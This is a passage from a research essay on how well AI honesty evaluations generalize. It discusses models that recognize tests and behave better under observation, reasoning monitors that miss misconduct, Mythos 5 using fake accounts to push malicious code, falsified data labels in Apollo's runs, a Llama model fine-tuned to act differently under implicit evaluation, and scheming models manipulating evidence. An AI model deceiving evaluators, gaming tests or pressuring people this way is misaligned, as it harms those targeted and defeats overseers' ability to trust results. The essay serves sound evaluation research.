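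OpenAI's monitor judged misconduct by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misconduct. Astra also did better on the tests with the broken search tool and the planted hacking target, which are less affected by this problem because what the model said or did is visible without its reasoning.

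User complaints are another source of evidence. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged an error, and Astra repeated fewer of those errors than Sol. But users flag only the errors they notice, so these conversations would rarely include errors about things users had no way of knowing, which are the errors that matter in a domain nobody can check.

### When the model recognizes a test

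All of this evidence is weaker if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Let *s* be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, *b*ₛ its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and *b*ₙ its rate in the others. Then:

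Observed rate = *s* × *b*ₛ + (1 − *s*) × *b*ₙ

Suppose a model lies 25% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never lies when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, its observed lying rate is 0.04 × 25%, or 1%. The model would look nearly honest, and from this result alone a developer couldn't distinguish it from a model that lies 1% of the time everywhere. The lying rates in this example are invented, and considering the possibility of a test isn't the same as believing it or acting on it.

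Some evidence suggests that suspecting a test does affect a model's choices. Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal activations review audit transcripts, and a judge score whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive decision. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. The change could go either way, because a model that suspects a test may behave well to get a good mark, or carelessly because it believes the situation isn't real.

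Impossible tasks are especially easy to recognize as tests, since few real users ask for something contradictory. On OpenAI's hacking exercises, much of Astra's reasoning about the test was about whether the task was impossible on purpose. Falling rates on such tasks may therefore partly reflect models getting better at recognizing tests. OpenAI suggests treating tests with a lot of this reasoning like contaminated ones.

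In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for its evaluation, similarly concluded in OpenAI's system card that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

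The simplest response is to remove clues that reveal the test to the model. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that names a file scheming_test.py. Subtler clues are harder to find, and a model may notice some that no human reviewer would think to check for.

OpenAI's replays of real work go further because the tasks weren't written as tests. Still, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the original conversations. On tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. This is evidence that stated suspicion didn't produce the improvement, but it doesn't rule out suspicion the model never wrote down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always verbalize its awareness of tests, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation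 that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, so Anthropic has tried suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and observing how it then behaves. If it behaves worse, some of its good behaviour depended on the suspicion. If its behaviour doesn't change, that is reassuring only if the researchers found the right representations, and probes often detect something other than what their makers intended. Suppression might also disturb the model's general caution, so the experiment needs a comparison in which researchers disturb unrelated representations by the same amount.

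In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic also asks it to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, test results would hold even if the model recognized every test. But confirming it requires comparing how the model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't, and there are few cases in which the newest models don't suspect one.

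Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model says the situation isn't real. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whether or not the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

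Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized the test. Running the same scenarios with the newer models' test awareness suppressed would help decide between these explanations. So would watching how they behave in real use, where a model that suspects a test is usually wrong.

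## What an experiment with known answers can say about questions without them

Researchers can catch some dishonest answers without an answer key, but to measure how far trained honesty carries over, they have to mark answers right or wrong. They can do this only with questions somebody can answer. Applying the results to questions nobody can answer requires an assumption about how the two kinds of question are related.

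### From one level to the next

Joe Carlsmith gives a simple version of the argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Suppose people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. If they train a model on level 1 and it does well on level 2, they have some evidence that it would also do well on level 3. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, because people judge the process that produced a piece of work instead of the work itself. For example, a reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote and reviewed it.

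The inference depends on the step from level 2 to level 3 resembling the step from level 1 to level 2 in the ways that affect the model's behaviour. That may be roughly true for skill at physics, but it is less plausible for honesty, because people can check levels 1 and 2. An honest reporter and a human simulator would give the same answers on those levels and differ only on level 3, where nobody could see the difference.

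Researchers could remove part of the problem by using non-experts' labels at level 1 and questions that non-experts get wrong at level 2. The first step would then also take the model beyond what its trainers could check. Researchers would still have to assume that going beyond what non-experts can check is like going beyond what anyone can check.

Christiano's case for studying a few large jumps, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, needs a similar assumption. The jump to questions that people never get right is a large one, so he wants evidence from other large jumps. But even if all the jumps are alike, a few of them leave a lot of doubt. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much. If every success rate seems equally likely at the start, then after *s* successes in *n* attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is:

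P(next success) = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Christiano's four levels of question are separated by three jumps, and researchers can test only the first two. If both succeed, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 75% probability that the third will too. After a thousand successes in a thousand attempts, it would give 99.9% for the next attempt.

Christiano acknowledged that a division into categories such as grammar, definitions and tone may not be much like the division between questions people can and can't answer. This worried him less than the effect of pretraining, because he thought experiments could reveal the conditions under which honesty carries over. Researchers could then check whether the questions people can't answer meet those conditions. For example, they might find that honesty carries over whenever the model knows the subject well, whether or not its trainers do. They would no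 longer have to assume that honesty carries over in the same way between any two kinds of question, but they would have to assume that they had found every condition that matters.

In a later essay, Carlsmith describes a case where this kind of inference seems safe. Developers train an AI never to press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. The AI has never dealt with a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict how it will behave with one, the developers could keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then test the AI with each group. If it never presses the button in these tests, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

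The inference is convincing because supporting the Dolphins has nothing to do with the reasons for pressing the button. But unanswerable questions differ from the others in that nobody can check the answers, and that same difference would let a human simulator give false ones unnoticed. Carlsmith describes a related limit on his own argument. When an AI moves from situations where it can't do serious harm to situations where it can, the change may differ in kind from every shift that researchers can safely study.

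### A proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the *true task*, which people want a model to do, from a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. The tasks look similar, and a model that learned to predict the results might understand a great deal about what drives models' behaviour.

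Suppose, though, that the existing evaluations give a high score to any model that answers consistently. The trained model would learn to predict high scores for consistent human simulators, and it might then design new experiments that also fail to detect them. The proxy is therefore no better than the evaluations it was built from. The developers couldn't discover the problem by grading the new designs. If they could grade them reliably, they could measure transfer directly, but then the task would be one they could supervise.

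Bowkis and colleagues think models write well because people are good at judging writing, so developers can train on human feedback about it or about similar tasks. They consider this a simpler explanation for success at a fuzzy task than carry-over from reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks, which some people expect to extend to everything else as the range of training tasks widens. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, good writing is weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

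Running more studies helps only if they don't all depend on the same thing. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is wrong, they all fail. Papers can also share reviewers with the same biases or come from closely related AI agents. Some of these connections would be hard to notice, and they can change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

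Many of the separate successes in honesty research may have the same cause. Most of the models in these experiments were pretrained on human answers to similar questions. If that explains why training carried over, the cause would be absent for questions that no human has answered.

### Ten tests or one

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be an honest reporter or a human simulator, and considers no other possibility. By Bayes' rule, each test result changes the odds as follows:

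Odds after = odds before × P(result if honest reporter) / P(result if human simulator)

On a test made of ordinary checked questions, an honest reporter passes with probability 0.95 and a simulator with probability 0.90. One pass multiplies the odds by only 1.06. The table compares ten such passes with a single pass on questions that the model's trainers could not have checked but somebody else can:

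| Result | Probability if honest reporter | Probability if human simulator | Chance of honest reporter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passes on checked questions, all independent | 0.60 | 0.35 | 63% |
| Ten passes on checked questions, all with one cause | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| One pass on questions the trainers couldn't check | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |

When the ten results share one cause, a model that passes one test passes them all, so ten passes are no more evidence than one. A developer who can't tell whether the results are independent, and gives each possibility a 50% chance, should end up at about 55%. That is nearer to the 51% for a shared cause than to the 63% for independent results, because ten straight passes are more likely if the results share a cause. Seeing them raises the chance of a shared cause from 50% to about 66%.

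Passing the one harder test is stronger evidence than passing all ten easy ones. Reaching 75% with easy tests would take 21 independent passes in a row.

Repeating the harder test eventually stops helping too. The figure of 0.3 assumes that a simulator predicts what the people who trained it would say. A simulator that predicts what better-informed experts would say might pass as often as an honest reporter. If there is a 50% chance that any simulator is of this kind, one pass raises the probability that the model is an honest reporter to only 60%. Ten independent passes raise it to about 67%, and further passes can't raise it much more, because they don't distinguish an honest reporter from a simulator of experts. A developer would need a different test on which the experts are wrong as well.

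The example also leaves out models that follow neither policy everywhere. A model might be honest about physics, where its training was good, but tell people what they want to hear about politics. A developer would have to include that possibility in the calculation before using it to predict the model's honesty on a new subject.

### Which further test to run

Scientists have long faced the same choice between repeating an experiment and changing it. Jonah Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that getting the same result in a new way adds support for the favoured explanation when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ways did not. People should expect the result to recur if the favoured explanation is right and to disappear if the rival is.

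One of his examples is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. The grains had an unusual shape, which might have explained the movement, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. To test whether a vital force in living matter was responsible, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and these also moved. Later physicists changed the container, the liquid and the lighting. Jean Perrin could conclude that the motion came from within the liquid because such tests had eliminated the alternatives.

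Many of these experiments were almost identical. The change from pollen to powdered stone mattered only because a vital force could not explain the result with stone. Testing pollen from a thousand more species would still have left the vital force as a possible explanation. Similarly, a good score on one more honesty benchmark often doesn't rule out a human simulator, which would also do well on the new subject because the people who labelled the training data know the answers.

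Choosing a better test therefore starts with asking what else could have produced the good results so far:

| Other explanation for good results | Where it predicts a bad result |
|---|---|
| The model predicts what its trainers would say | Questions the trainers get wrong |
| The model predicts what experts would say | Forecasts on which the experts turn out to be wrong |
| The model repeats explanations from its pretraining text | A subject left out of that text |

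Researchers also need a realistic estimate of how often a simulator would pass a test, because the test's value depends on that rate. They could build a simulator by training a copy of the model to predict non-experts' answers, including their mistakes, and then give it the test. If the copy passed as often as the model under study, the test would be of little use, however difficult it looked.

### A theory of generalization or a better way to grade

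Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to make a training proxy trustworthy. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict what a model will do on the true task without grading it. Or they could get better at grading the true task, so that they can check whether the training carried over.

A predictive theory faces a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, scientists test whether a substance causes cancer in rats because they can't test it on people. But to know that rats are a good stand-in for people, they would seem to need to know already what the substance does to people, which would make the rat test unnecessary.

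*External Validity* (2015) argues that predictions don't face this circle, because the conditions for a good prediction about a new population are already well understood. Even if that is right, researchers still have to find out whether those conditions hold. *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) makes this point about statistical methods that carry results from one population to another. The methods identify the assumptions that would justify an inference, but the evidence for those assumptions has to come from somewhere else. Khosrowi also observes that modest conclusions usually need weaker assumptions. So it should be easier to support the claim that some training makes a model more honest about unanswerable questions than the claim that it makes the model honest 95% of the time.

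Steel's own answer is to compare the steps of a process instead of its final result. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers compared how rats, mice and humans break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice were extremely effective at making the poisons harmless, but rats and humans were not. The researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without running an experiment that gave people aflatoxins.

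Something similar may be possible with AI. Developers can't mark a model's answers to questions nobody can check, but they can record its internal activations as it answers. If they knew which internal steps produce an honest answer to a checked question, they could see whether the same steps produce the answer to an unchecked one. The introspection research that traced models' choices and self-reports to the same parts of the network is a small example of this. But the aflatoxin researchers knew that species were likely to differ in metabolism, and nobody yet has comparable knowledge about honesty.

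Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a theory of this kind by training models on different proxies and seeing which training helps most with research projects finished after the models' training data ended. Older, weaker models would be useful because more research has appeared since their training. A theory that predicted which training would help most would deserve more trust than one that explained the result afterwards, but all of its successes would be on questions that people had managed to answer.

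With better grading, developers would have to infer less from tasks with known answers. If a slow method such as debate could judge answers on the true task, developers could train on a proxy that is faster to grade and use the slow method to check a sample. Most such methods break a hard question into easier ones, and Bowkis and colleagues think some of the pieces will still need difficult judgements. For example, somebody would have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the safety of another model. The uncertainties in the answers would also be correlated, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine such answers. Breaking up the question can still help if people judge each piece more reliably than the whole, but researchers can confirm this directly only on questions with known answers.

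### Models that manipulate the evidence

Carlsmith says his argument about levels doesn't work for models that are scheming, or that otherwise succeed in manipulating the evidence about how they will generalize. A model whose goal is to have people rely on it at level 3 has a reason to behave well at level 2, so that behaviour does not predict what it will do at level 3. In the invented example, such a model would pass any test it recognizes about as often as an honest reporter would, so a pass would hardly change the odds between the two.

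Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes the point more generally. If two models would produce the same results with the same probabilities throughout an evaluation, no rule based on those results can tell them apart, however differently they behave elsewhere. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using ordinary supervised training. The model complied fully when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt did so only implicitly. The experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises when nobody trains for it.

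Questions that the trainers get wrong can expose a human simulator, but a scheming model that knew the right answers could simply give them.

For this reason, Carlsmith treats ruling out manipulation as a separate step to complete before relying on any study of how honesty generalizes. He considers it the hardest part of his plan. He warns that training against a detector of scheming, like training against a lie detector, may only teach a model to hide better. Using the detector only to check models is less risky, but developers who keep changing their methods until a model passes are still selecting for models that pass.

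### When a failure tells more than a success

Passing the harder test raised the probability of an honest reporter from 50% to 75%. Failing it would have lowered the probability to 12.5%, because an honest reporter fails only 10% of the time and a simulator fails 70% of the time. A failure shifts the probability more than a pass does, and this difference is greater on the ordinary test. Almost any model would pass that test, so a pass raises the probability only from 50% to 51%, while a failure lowers it to 33%.

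One clear case of dishonesty disproves the claim that a model is honest on every question, while a success is only consistent with it. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats good behaviour in tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence of alignment. A failure is also informative even if the model was trying to look honest, because it failed despite trying.

But a failure counts against honesty only if the model could have given the right answer. Suppose an honest reporter has only a 50% chance of knowing the physics in the harder test, and without this knowledge passes 30% of the time, like the simulator. A failure now lowers the probability that the reporter is honest to 36% instead of 12.5%, and a pass raises it to 67% instead of 75%. Both results are more informative if researchers first establish that the model has the knowledge, as in Christiano's French experiment.

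A success can also be the more informative result. Suppose a test asks a model to review its training labels, and the model passes if it points out a mistake that all the labellers made. An honest reporter might pass half the time and a simulator of the labellers 5% of the time. If the model initially had a 50% chance of being an honest reporter, a pass would raise that to 91%, while a failure would lower it only to 34%. Tests like this are worth running even if most honest models fail them.

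It also matters whether the experiment makes honesty harder or easier than the situation it stands in for. In the aflatoxin research, the poison attached to DNA less in rats than in humans, which, as Trott notes, suggests that the danger to people is at least as great as the danger to rats. An honesty experiment could aim for a similar margin by using training labels with more predictable mistakes than real checkers make. If the model still reported what it knew, the result would be more reassuring than the same score with clean labels. A failure is most worrying when the conditions were easy. If a model registered the tone of a French letter but misreported it, despite all the honest explanations of French in its pretraining text, developers would have little reason to trust its reports on subjects that nobody has explained.
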